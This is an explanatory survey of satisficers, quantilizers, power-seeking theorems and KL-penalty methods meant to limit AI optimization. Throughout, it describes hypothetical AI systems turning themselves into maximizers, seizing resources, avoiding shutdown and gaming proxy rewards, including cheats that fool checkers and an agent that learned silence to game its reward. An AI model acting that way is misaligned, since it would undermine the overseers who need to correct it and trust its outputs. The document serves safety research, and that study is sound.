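The rules can recommend very different plans. One commenter on the post considered a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. It yields ten paperclips on average, so it meets the satisficer's target even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. The capped maximizer values the same gamble at 9 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so it prefers a plan that simply makes nine. A low target for expected utility therefore doesn't guarantee a modest but reliable result.

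### Any acceptable plan will do

The satisficer's rule also doesn't determine which acceptable plan the machine chooses. By 2015 Armstrong considered this the real problem with satisficers. His example was a machine that needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can press a button to make one paperclip. Pressing the button meets the target, but so does sending out a second machine to turn the universe into cream cheese and then pressing the button.

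A more capable planner can make this worse even if the target stays the same. Suppose a weak planner knows ten ordinary plans that reach the target and picks one at random. A stronger planner knows those ten and 990 others that involve seizing other people's machines. If it also picks at random, it will seize machines 99% of the time.

The obvious remedy is a rule for choosing among acceptable plans. One commenter on Armstrong's 2011 post said that people usually want satisfaction quickly, and another replied that a machine built that way would maximize speed. The fastest way to get nine paperclips may be to take them from somebody's desk. A preference for plans with few side effects would be safer, but the designer would have to define side effects, which another commenter noted may be as hard as writing a safe utility function. *Satisficer*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists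 two posts from March 2015 in which Armstrong set out to define and create a more limited satisficer.

### Handing the job to a maximizer

A machine that can rewrite itself or build other machines has a further option, which is to leave the job to a maximizer. Armstrong's 2011 argument rests on this inequality:

E[U, if some agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U, if some agent satisfices U]

A maximizer always takes the option with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. So if a satisficer could reach its target, a maximizer in its place could too. If the satisficer's original plan is complicated and becoming a maximizer is simple, the second is the easier way to meet the target. Armstrong allowed an exception where other agents punish maximizers. Otherwise, he concluded, we should assume that satisficers are about as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers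 have found a very good way to stop them from becoming maximizers.

The inequality shows that a satisficer would accept building a maximizer, but not that it would prefer to. If an ordinary plan already reaches nine, the satisficer gains nothing from a higher number. Armstrong's conclusion therefore depends on how the satisficer chooses among acceptable plans, a gap he later emphasized.

The argument is stronger when ordinary behavior falls short of the target. In an example from the comments, which Armstrong added to his post, Sally the Satisficer is on a game show and needs an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she can refuse them and take ten instead. As a satisficer, she would accept the nine, so before the toss her prospects are:

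0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5

A maximizer would hold out for the ten:

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9

Sally can reach her target only by changing how she will decide later, so she turns herself into a maximizer.

If she could choose a complete strategy before the toss and stick to it, she would refuse the nine paperclips, as a maximizer would, without needing to rewrite herself. But she would not behave like a maximizer in every game. With a target of 8.5, both strategies would be good enough, and she would use her tie-breaking rule to choose between them.

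Another reply is to give the machine an upper limit as well as a lower one. A commenter suggested a score of 1 if the expected number of paperclips lies between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. A paperclip maximizer would overshoot, so the machine would have a reason not to build one. In 2017 Armstrong described a broader class of agents that generally have no reason to become maximizers. They score plans by a function of expected utility that rises over some ranges and falls over others. For example, an agent might lose a point for each paperclip the expected number is above or below nine. A plan expected to yield nine would score 0, and handing the job to a maximizer expected to make a million would score −999,991.

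These examples refute the claim that every agent has a reason to turn itself into a maximizer of its original utility, but they don't show that the agents are harmless. An agent that aims for exactly nine could still build a powerful helper that also aims for nine, and that helper could do damage. Another commenter mentioned a paperclip machine that copies itself, which could be extremely dangerous without maximizing anything.

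### Never certain enough

A capped maximizer can always gain from being more certain that it has reached its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes this problem in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a guide written for a reading group on the book, summarizes it with an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once the AI seems to have made them, it can always raise its expected utility a little by making more certain that there really are ten. It may therefore keep acquiring equipment for checking, long after it has made the paperclips.

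Suppose the machine scores 1 if there are ten paperclips and 0 if not, so its expected utility is the probability that there are ten. It starts with a probability of 99%, and each recount halves the chance of a mistake. One recount raises the probability to 99.5%, two to 99.75%, and ten to about 99.999%. If recounts carry no penalty, the machine never has a reason to stop. Once ordinary recounts can't reveal anything new, it has a reason to get better cameras, and then more computers to check the cameras.

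A satisficer with a threshold of 95% would stop before the first recount, so the certainty problem affects the capped maximizer but not Armstrong's satisficer. Unlike the satisficer, the capped maximizer has a definite way to choose among plans, since it always takes the one most likely to succeed. But that rule also makes it recount, so switching designs replaces one problem with another.

One reply is to deduct from the score for each recount. If the deduction is 0.0001, the sixth recount is worth making because it removes an error of about 0.00016, and the seventh is not because it removes only 0.00008. But this works only if the designer sets a deduction for everything the machine might use. If recounts on its own computer lower the score and recounts on a neighbor's computer don't, the machine can score higher by using the neighbor's.

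The reading-group guide mentions other possible restraints, including short time horizons, aversion to risk and goals that take few resources to achieve. A machine that must have ten paperclips by noon has no reason to recount them after noon. Drastic measures may still help it before then, though a short deadline leaves little time for them. One participant proposed limits on the machine's computing, energy, working area and required certainty, but added that Bostrom had considered very similar ideas and still thought such an AI would be extremely hard to constrain.

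### Counting goals

These objections describe what a satisficer could do. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli tried to prove what many kinds of agent, including satisficers, tend to do. "Power" here means roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner and colleagues had earlier proved that, in certain environments, most goals make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. The 2022 paper shows that this result depends on retargetability rather than optimal choice. A decision procedure is retargetable if changing its goal parameter readily changes which outcome it brings about.

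Their main example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose his goal assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple in one of the six possible orders. The fourth column of the table below gives the maximizer's choice for each order. The last column adds the choice of a satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5.

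| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer's choice | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | 1/2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | 1/2 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | 1/2 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | 1/2 |

The maximizer survives under four of the six goals. For any goal that values the ghost most, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's gives a goal that favors the cherry, and swapping it with the apple's gives one that favors the apple. Each swap turns different starting goals into different new goals, so at least twice as many goals favor survival as favor death.

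The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die under two of the goals, and equally likely to survive or die under the other four. Its average chance of surviving across all six goals is 2/3, the same as the maximizer's. If its aspiration level were 0, it would accept any outcome and survive with probability 2/3 under every goal. Lowering the level makes its choice depend less on the goal but doesn't change its average chance of surviving.

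This is because both procedures depend only on the values of the outcomes, so if two outcomes swap values, they also swap their chances of being chosen. Turner and Tadepalli proved that every procedure that decides purely by expected utility is retargetable in this way, including one that always picks the worst outcome. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, ranked by the proxy objective. The result also covers quantilizers whose base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. In the Pac-Man example, a quantilizer that keeps the top two-thirds makes the same choices as the satisficer with a level of 5. A base distribution that favors trusted behavior can break the symmetry between outcomes.

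A procedure that always picks the ghost, whatever the goal, isn't retargetable. Pressing buttons at random also might not lead to survival, because Pac-Man would probably run into a ghost. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. The satisficer in the table is like the driver with a random destination, since it picks an outcome and then does whatever is needed to get there.

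### What "most goals" means

The general theorem compares two sets of outcomes, *A* and *B*. In the example, *A* contains the ghost and *B* contains the two fruits. Let p(B | θ) be the probability that the agent chooses something in *B* when its goal is θ. If there are *n* suitable ways to rearrange the values, then among all rearrangements θ′ of any goal:

number with p(B | θ′) > p(A | θ′) ≥ n × number with p(B | θ′) < p(A | θ′)

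In Pac-Man, *n* is 2, and the maximizer's figures are 4 and 2. If surviving led to 100 different outcomes instead of two, *n* would be 100.

"Most goals" therefore means most rearrangements of the same values. The theorem weights every rearrangement equally, including ones that nobody would ever program, so the goals that designers are likely to choose might all be among the exceptions.

Having more options isn't always enough, either. Suppose going right lets the agent choose between two gambles, a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, or the reverse. The three outcomes are now worth 10, 8 and 0, in some order. If the ghost is worth 8, the better gamble is worth only 0.7 × 10 = 7, so a maximizer goes left, as it also does if the ghost is worth 10. Four of the six rearrangements therefore favor death, even though there are two options on the right and only one on the left.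 The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires the larger set to contain copies of the smaller one, and a gamble is not a copy of a guaranteed outcome.

Turner and Tadepalli extended the analysis to Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. Many more screens are reachable outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that picks its final screen by value will leave the room under most goals. DQN, an early learning program, explored too poorly to ever leave the room. Changing its reward could not send it elsewhere, so it was not retargetable in this respect. By contrast, if a program that can reach a few more rooms stays in the first one for a key, swapping the values of the key and a sword outside makes it go for the sword.

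Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach a system many different tasks. On this account, today's weak agents may be safe only because they can't yet find plans for gaining power. A low target would not make up for losing that protection. But Turner and Tadepalli present their discussion of advanced training as speculative, and they name several situations where the results don't apply or aren't worrying. In one, the AI wants what people want, as with a robot mapmaker that people would like to keep working.

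### Thorstad's reply

A goal that power would serve is not the same as an agent that seeks power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that arguments about AI risk often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
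- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To get from the first claim to the third, one has to show that AI agents would care so little about such things that they would accept catastrophe to gain power.

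Thorstad's earlier *What power seeking theorems do not show* examined a wider range of these theorems. The 2026 paper concentrates on the 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues and raises three objections, which Thorstad expects to apply to many of its successors. The first is that the theorem supports a different premise. It concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which would explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't show that an AI would try. An agent with "power" in the theorem's sense is well placed to achieve its goals, which might be to help people or save the whales.

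Thorstad's second objection concerns how the theorem counts outcomes. The theorem treats shutdown as a single state that the agent can't leave. Suppose designers replace that state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where an agent can move around forever, counting sheep, but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favor going there. Either this is right, and designers can solve the problem by building a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard Dreamland as much the same as shutdown. In the second case, we can learn little about what agents will do by counting states.

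The third objection is that rearranged goals don't motivate anyone. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Most rearrangements of the four values favor a crime. But the person acts on their actual values, which weren't picked at random, with equal odds, from all the rearrangements. Similarly, training may make some goals much more likely than others.

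This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, but a satisficer that picks at random is a partial exception. Suppose the person in Thorstad's example accepts any outcome worth at least −200. Helping, robbing and blackmailing the old lady are all good enough, so the chance that she gets help is one in three. Each additional crime worth at least −200 lowers that chance further. A maximizer with the same values would help her however many crimes were available, and so would a satisficer with an aspiration level of 0. The number of bad options therefore affects how an agent with good values and a lax standard behaves, even if nobody rearranges its goal.

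Dreamland would affect this kind of satisficer too. The satisficer gives every acceptable outcome the same chance, so dividing one harmless state into a thousand would make it far more likely to end up somewhere harmless, and dividing a harmful state would have the opposite effect. It would be hard to trust, because its safety would depend on how the designer happened to divide up the world.

Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems will have goals as badly wrong as the argument requires. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research if it were a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a system can recognize what a badly worded goal leaves out, but it is much weaker evidence about how a system would act on its own over a long period.

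Turner also now says that he was wrong to defend the study of optimal policies against a critic who called it misguided, and that this made his work less useful. He thinks the 2021 paper, and to a lesser degree the 2022 paper, wrongly assumed that a trained agent will aim for its reward. Reward changes an agent's behavior during training, but the agent need not end up wanting reward. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan by comparing the expected utilities of outcomes, as the satisficers in the table do.

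### What happened to the order of search

These discussions draw little on the classical literature on satisficing. The discussion of Armstrong's post takes its definition of satisficing from Wikipedia. Turner and Tadepalli cite Simon's 1956 paper but no other classical work on the subject, and Thorstad's references don't include Simon. In the reading group on Bostrom's book, a commenter brought up Simon to argue that a sensibly designed mind would not maximize a single objective.

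As a result, the arguments mostly concern a different agent from Simon's. His satisficer examines options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. The satisficer in the Pac-Man table knows all the outcomes and picks at random among the acceptable ones.

The difference can reverse the result. Suppose Pac-Man has an aspiration level of 5 and always considers the ghost first. He accepts it whenever it is worth 5 or 10, as it is under four of the six goals, so most goals now lead to death. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem doesn't apply, because the choice depends on the order in which he considers the outcomes as well as their values. Turner has noted that imitation can fall outside the theorem in a similar way, since an imitator is biased toward the behavior it has seen.

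In Pac-Man this bias is fatal, but a designer could use it for safety by putting a harmless option first, such as shutting down or asking a person. The agent would then choose that option whenever it was good enough. This protection depends on a low aspiration level. If Pac-Man's level rises to 10, he accepts the ghost under only two of the six goals, the same two as a maximizer. The designer would also need to know which options are harmless and make sure the agent considers them first.

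## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

A designer who can't list the harmless options may still be able to name a way of choosing that seldom does harm, such as doing what careful people do. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which starts from such behavior and departs from it by a limited amount. The designer supplies a probability distribution over actions, called the base distribution, and trusts it to be acceptably safe. The quantilizer ranks these actions by the proxy objective and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

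MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the quantilizer, describes it as a formal version of satisficing. Unlike Armstrong's satisficer, which may choose any acceptable plan, a quantilizer chooses among the top actions in proportion to their base probabilities, so actions that were rare in the base distribution stay fairly rare.

### A bound on harm

Let D(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution, and Q(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. To get Q from D, the quantilizer keeps the highest-ranked actions that together have probability *q*, drops the others, and divides by *q* so that the new probabilities add up to 1. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely:

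Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If c(*a*) is the harm that action *a* does, and it is never negative, multiplying both sides by it and adding over all actions gives:

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · c(a)

Expected harm therefore grows at most 1/q-fold. The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is, so the designer doesn't have to foresee it.

Suppose a program chooses rules for a telephone help desk, and its base distribution copies the choices of experienced managers. A manager would choose a rule that cuts off emergency calls one time in 1,000. This rule closes more calls than any other, so a maximizer would always choose it. A 0.1-quantilizer would choose it 1% of the time, and a 0.01-quantilizer 10% of the time.

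Even a 1% risk per choice adds up if the program chooses often. Over 100 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The managers would have about a 10% chance over the same number of choices.

### Choosing *q*

A smaller *q* raises the proxy score and loosens the bound on harm. To balance the two, the designer needs an estimate of *k*, the average hidden harm under the base distribution. The quantilizer's true value is then at least its average proxy score minus k/q.

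If proxy scores under the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top fraction *q* has an average score of 1 − q/2. The table shows the guarantee when *k* is 0.02.

| *q* | Average proxy score | Largest possible average harm | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.4 | 0.575 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 2 | −1.005 |

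The best choice is *q* = √(2k), which is 0.2 here, so the program accepts any action that scores above 0.8. A house seller who pays 0.02 for each offer should set the same threshold. The two problems match because a program can quantilize by drawing actions from the base distribution until one passes the threshold. That takes 1/q draws on average, and in the worst case each draw adds *k* to the expected harm, just as each offer adds to the seller's costs. Better hardware raises the seller's threshold but doesn't change *k*, which depends only on the behavior in the base distribution.

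The designer can see the second column of the table but not the third. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that adjusting such a setting will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studied quantilizing agents that receive faulty rewards, but left open how an agent could set its own threshold.

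### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that no rule gets a higher proxy score than a quantilizer under the same limit on harm. If a rule makes an action ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution, and all the hidden harm comes from that action, expected harm grows tenfold. A designer who knows nothing else about the harm and wants to keep it within a factor of ten must therefore limit every action to ten times its base probability. A 0.1-quantilizer gets the highest proxy score within that limit by giving the top-ranked actions the most probability allowed. Best-of-10 sampling also makes no answer more than ten times as likely, but when scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it averages only 0.91, compared with the quantilizer's 0.95.

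In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), Taylor applied the same result to proxies that overestimate the true value. If the overestimate averages at most *k* across the base distribution, some quantilizer gives the best worst-case outcome, unless that outcome is worse than doing nothing.

A quantilizer offers much stronger protection than a program that adds a bonus for typical behavior to the proxy score and picks the action with the highest total. That program puts all its probability on one action. If the action had a base probability of 0.1%, it is now 1,000 times as likely.

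### When imitation or maximizing does better

Taylor's theorem treats everything missing from the proxy as harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) also allows for hidden benefits. It splits an action's true value into its proxy score, *U*, and a hidden part that may be positive or negative, and assumes the hidden part averages at least −k in human demonstrations. The best guarantee then depends on how positive and how negative the hidden part can be.

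| Hidden part of an action's value | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| At most *c*, with no lower limit | Quantilizer | E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c, with no upper limit | Maximizer or imitator, whichever guarantees more | max U − c, or E_D[U] − k |
| No limit in either direction | Imitator | E_D[U] − k |

When *c* is 0, the first row is Taylor's result. The second row covers tasks where nothing can go very wrong, so the designer can accept the worst case and take the highest score.

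Large hidden benefits are a problem because they can mask harm in the average. Suppose a doctor gives two treatments equally often. One has a hidden benefit of 100 and the other a hidden harm of 100, so they cancel out on average across the doctor's demonstrations. If the proxy ranks the harmful treatment higher, a 0.5-quantilizer always chooses it, while an imitator chooses it only half the time, as the doctor does.

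Imitation can also be the better choice when the first row applies. If all the demonstrated actions have the same proxy score, lowering *q* weakens the guarantee without raising the proxy score.

### Three simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks, each with a proxy that a maximizer could exploit.

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley to a finish line | 901 | Position to the right at each moment | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
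| Hopper: move a one-legged robot forward | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball: score points without trapping the ball | 380 | Points | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To build the quantilizers, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the proxy and trained neural networks to imitate only the top fraction. The quantilizers got better true scores than the maximizer on all three tasks. They clearly beat an imitator of all the demonstrations only in Hopper, and only with *q* = 0.01, and they did somewhat worse than the imitator in Mountain Car and Video Pinball.

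This is nearly the reverse of what the theory suggests. Video Pinball is the only one of the three tasks where quantilizers have a guarantee, because trapping the ball can only lower the true score. The amount of data may explain the mismatch. With *q* = 0.01, the network had about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. Carey notes that a network trained this way only approximates a quantilizer, so even the Video Pinball guarantee doesn't strictly cover it.

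The experiments therefore support staying near human behavior more strongly than they support quantilizing. In Hopper, people whose robots leaned further forward also tended to do better, so leaning was a useful proxy among the demonstrations, even though a maximizer could exploit it.

### Where the base distribution comes from

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary behavior carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, a 0.1-quantilizer may raise the risk to 20%. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking result covers quantilizers that use a uniform distribution over outcomes, so such a distribution can't replace one based on trusted behavior.

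Human behavior is the obvious source for the base distribution, but a very accurate model of a person may leave the quantilizer few alternatives. Suppose the model predicts with 99% confidence that a manager will choose a particular rule. Even if everything in the other 1% scores higher, a 0.1-quantilizer still picks the manager's rule 90% of the time. A less accurate model would offer more variety, but much of it would come from the model's errors.

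One reply is to vary the circumstances rather than the person. The designer could ask the model what the manager would do after seeing the options in a different order, or after thinking of a random word. Many plans that people don't choose never occurred to them, so small changes like these might bring up reasonable alternatives. But some changes could make the choice worse. If someone is deciding whether to wear a jacket, for example, the designer shouldn't vary the temperature of the room.

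### Safe steps and unsafe plans

A program can also assemble a very unusual plan from fairly ordinary steps. Suppose a harmful plan has six steps, and a person would take each step 10% of the time after taking the ones before it. A person would complete the plan once in a million attempts. A program that applies a 0.1-quantilizer at every step will always complete the plan if each step ranks highest when the program reaches it.

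The designer can avoid this by quantilizing over whole plans, which limits the probability to one in 100,000. But then a tenfold limit has to cover everything the program does. If that limit is spread evenly over 100 independent choices, each choice can become only about 1.02 times as likely, so the program can improve very little on imitation.

*Quantilization*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists a 2018 proposal by Vanessa Kosoy that lies between these extremes. It assumes that harm is a sum of hidden penalties for being in particular states of the world. Let Z(*s*) be the share of time a policy spends in state *s*, with later times counting for less. The program then chooses the policy π that maximizes:

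average reward − η · max over s of [Z_π(s) / Z_ref(s)]

Here "ref" is the trusted reference policy, and η is its assumed average hidden penalty. In the six-step example, suppose the reference policy spends a millionth of its time in the disaster state. A policy that visits no state more than ten times as often as the reference spends at most a hundred-thousandth of its time in that state, no matter how many steps lead to it.

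Kosoy showed that the time needed to compute such a policy grows only moderately with the size of the problem, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimizing. But the method requires a finite, known model of the world and data on how often the reference policy reaches each state, including states it almost never reaches.

### Short instructions and successors

In a 2021 post, itaibn0 argues that a quantilizer is practically equivalent to a perfect optimizer that can output only a short string of bits. Suppose *q* is about one in 1,000. Among about 1,000 plans drawn from the base distribution, the best will probably be near the top thousandth, and a ten-bit number is enough to identify it. Conversely, if the base distribution favors plans with short descriptions, any plan that ten bits can describe has a probability of roughly one in 1,000, so the quantilizer must choose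 something about as good. MIRI's researchers had already considered limiting an AI's outputs and found it unsatisfactory, so itaibn0 judged quantilizers a failure too.

The argument shows that the two designs can achieve similar proxy scores, but not that they do similar harm. The optimizer always sends the string with the highest score, even if it describes a disaster, whereas the quantilizer picks at random among high-scoring strings. The argument also assumes a base distribution in which short computer programs are reasonably likely, but people seldom type out and run unfamiliar programs. The argument is still a fair warning about small values of *q*, since ten bits may be enough to start something powerful.

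Armstrong objected that a satisficer might build a maximizer. MIRI's answer is that a quantilizer will rarely do this if building a maximizer is rare in the base distribution. If the base distribution describes a person who would hand the job to a maximizer once in a million decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000.

How likely a quantilizer is to delegate to a maximizer depends on whom it copies. Programmers often write software that maximizes some number, so a base distribution drawn from their work may make delegation quite likely. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. The bound limits the expected harm from the decision to build another machine, but it does not require the new machine to obey a bound of its own.

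### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Developers of language models use a related method. They train a model to earn a high proxy reward, *U*, and penalize it for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. If π is the new model's probability distribution over answers, the training maximizes:

E[U] − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

The KL divergence in this formula is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its reference probability. Ideally, such training multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(U/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was before, which is the same kind of limit that a quantilizer has.

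*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) works out what this means when a checking program simply passes or fails each answer. Suppose 10% of the reference model's answers are correct, 1% are cheats that fool the checker, and the rest fail. All passing answers get the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Cheats therefore remain one in 11 of the passing answers, whatever the penalty, and their share of all answers can rise from 1% to at most about 9%. This holds for each prompt considered separately, but a real model learns from many prompts at once, which can suppress or amplify cheating.

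A limit on average divergence is looser than a limit on the largest ratio. Suppose a disastrous action has a base probability of 0.1%, and a program makes that action as likely as its allowance permits. Each allowance in the table equals the divergence of a typical 0.1-quantilizer.

| What the designer limits | Allowance | Largest chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability ratio | 10 | 1% |
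| Chi-squared divergence: the average ratio, minus 1 | 9 | 10% |
| KL divergence: the average logarithm of the ratio | 2.3 | 43% |
| Total variation: the amount of probability moved | 0.9 | 90% |

Similarly, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that a limit on KL divergence from the reference model keeps cheating rare only if the limit is tight and the reference model rarely cheats.

### When the reference is a learned imitator

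The reference model is usually a prediction of what people would write, and such predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar situations. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio, Russell and colleagues (2024) argue that an advanced agent could exploit this unreliability.

An agent can have a low KL divergence from an imitator without being close to the people the imitator copies. Suppose people never take a certain action, but an imitator that can't rule it out gives it a probability of 0.5%. The imitator is still very close to the people. An agent that also takes the action 0.5% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people. A quantilizer with a learned base distribution has the same weakness, because it can raise that 0.5% to 5% when *q* is 0.1.

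The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about people's behavior and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people will go on behaving as before. Another is that they will do so until some event occurs, and then do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. Both fit all the data, since the event has never happened.

If the second program is 20 bits longer, it keeps at least about a millionth of the first one's weight. Once the event occurs, the agent can switch to maximizing reward with a one-time KL divergence of about 14, the natural logarithm of a million. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues proved that these run out extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

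They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and was also the reference model. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each conversation.

With a budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the divergence came at the start, because silence was easy to predict once it began. A budget of 10 had a similar but weaker effect. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the reference model's teaching above that of the 20-budget agents 89% of the time, and above that of the 10-budget agents 85% of the time.

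A KL of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent's behavior probably diverged more from real people's than from the model's. Longer conversations did not reduce the effect, because the agent could stay silent for longer within the same KL limit. Developers should therefore monitor the total divergence rather than the average per token.

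The experiment confirmed that an agent can push an imitator toward simple, unusual behavior, but not the theorem's claim that strategies earning nearly the maximum reward are simple. The only harm in the experiment was bad teaching.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0, 0.2% and 1%, the imitator gives it 0. The probabilities of all the actions may then add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the agent asks a person for help. As long as the true description of the trusted people is among the plausible hypotheses, an agent that stays close to this imitator stays at least as close to the people. But nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator, and the agent would sometimes have to wait for help.

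### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty can fail even when the reference is perfect, if the proxy occasionally makes huge errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that whether the penalty fails depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger.

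Suppose errors are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t³ chance of an error larger than *t*. Errors above 10,000 have a probability of one in a trillion. A model that makes such errors 0.1% of the time raises its average reward by at least 10, with a KL of only about 0.02. Making even larger errors less often can give the same gain with even less KL. The model's other answers hardly change, so it earns a very high reward while being no more useful than the reference. If the chance of an error larger than *t* were e^(−t) instead, the same change would need a KL of about 10.

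A 0.1-quantilizer could raise that one-in-a-trillion probability to at most one in 100 billion. This bound limits harm but doesn't guarantee improvement over the reference. If heavy-tailed errors are independent of true quality, a quantilizer with a very small *q* may do no better than the reference, and the same is true of best-of-n sampling with a very large *n*.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, relaxing the penalty keeps improving the result. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for extreme inputs to one of the models, but using the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the reward by less than 0.03, too little to be worth exploiting. But they doubt that errors in real reward models are independent of quality, and a dependence between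 the two could explain why over-optimization still happens.

### Setting the limit from data

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), the closest modern successor to the quantilizer, also limits the largest probability ratio, but uses data to choose the limit. The method starts with a safe policy, records of its actions and any violations, and a new, optimized policy. The user sets an acceptable level of risk. The method then estimates the risk under each limit by giving more weight to recorded actions that the new policy would take more often. It starts with a cautious limit, loosens it step by step, and stops before the estimated risk, plus a safety margin, exceeds the acceptable level.

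Suppose 1% of the safe policy's actions broke a rule and the user will accept 5%. Then the quantilizer's worst-case bound allows a ratio of at most 5. If the records show that the new policy mostly favors actions that broke no rules, the data may support a much higher ratio. In experiments on designing biological molecules, a moderate limit on the ratio improved the results, because the program wasted fewer tests on designs that could not work.

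This flexibility requires records of the relevant harm, while Taylor's bound also covers harm nobody has thought to measure. Prinster and colleagues' guarantee also concerns average risk. An average of 1% could mean a 1% risk in every round, or a 100% risk in one round out of 100 and none in the others. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) seeks a stricter guarantee, that the risk in any given round will rarely exceed the user's limit. It assumes that the program can always fall back on a policy already known to be safe.

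Other researchers have changed how they measure departure or tried to do without a limit on it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) optimizes performance under the worst true reward that is still correlated with the proxy, and measures departure with the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large ratios more heavily than KL does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) addresses tasks that have no good reference policy. In these tasks, a strong penalty keeps the program near poor behavior and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy, so the method repairs the proxy instead.

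*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward models whose reward barely changes when they are altered slightly, on the theory that the proxy is more accurate there. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that this theory assumes continuous actions and a true reward that never changes abruptly, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens.

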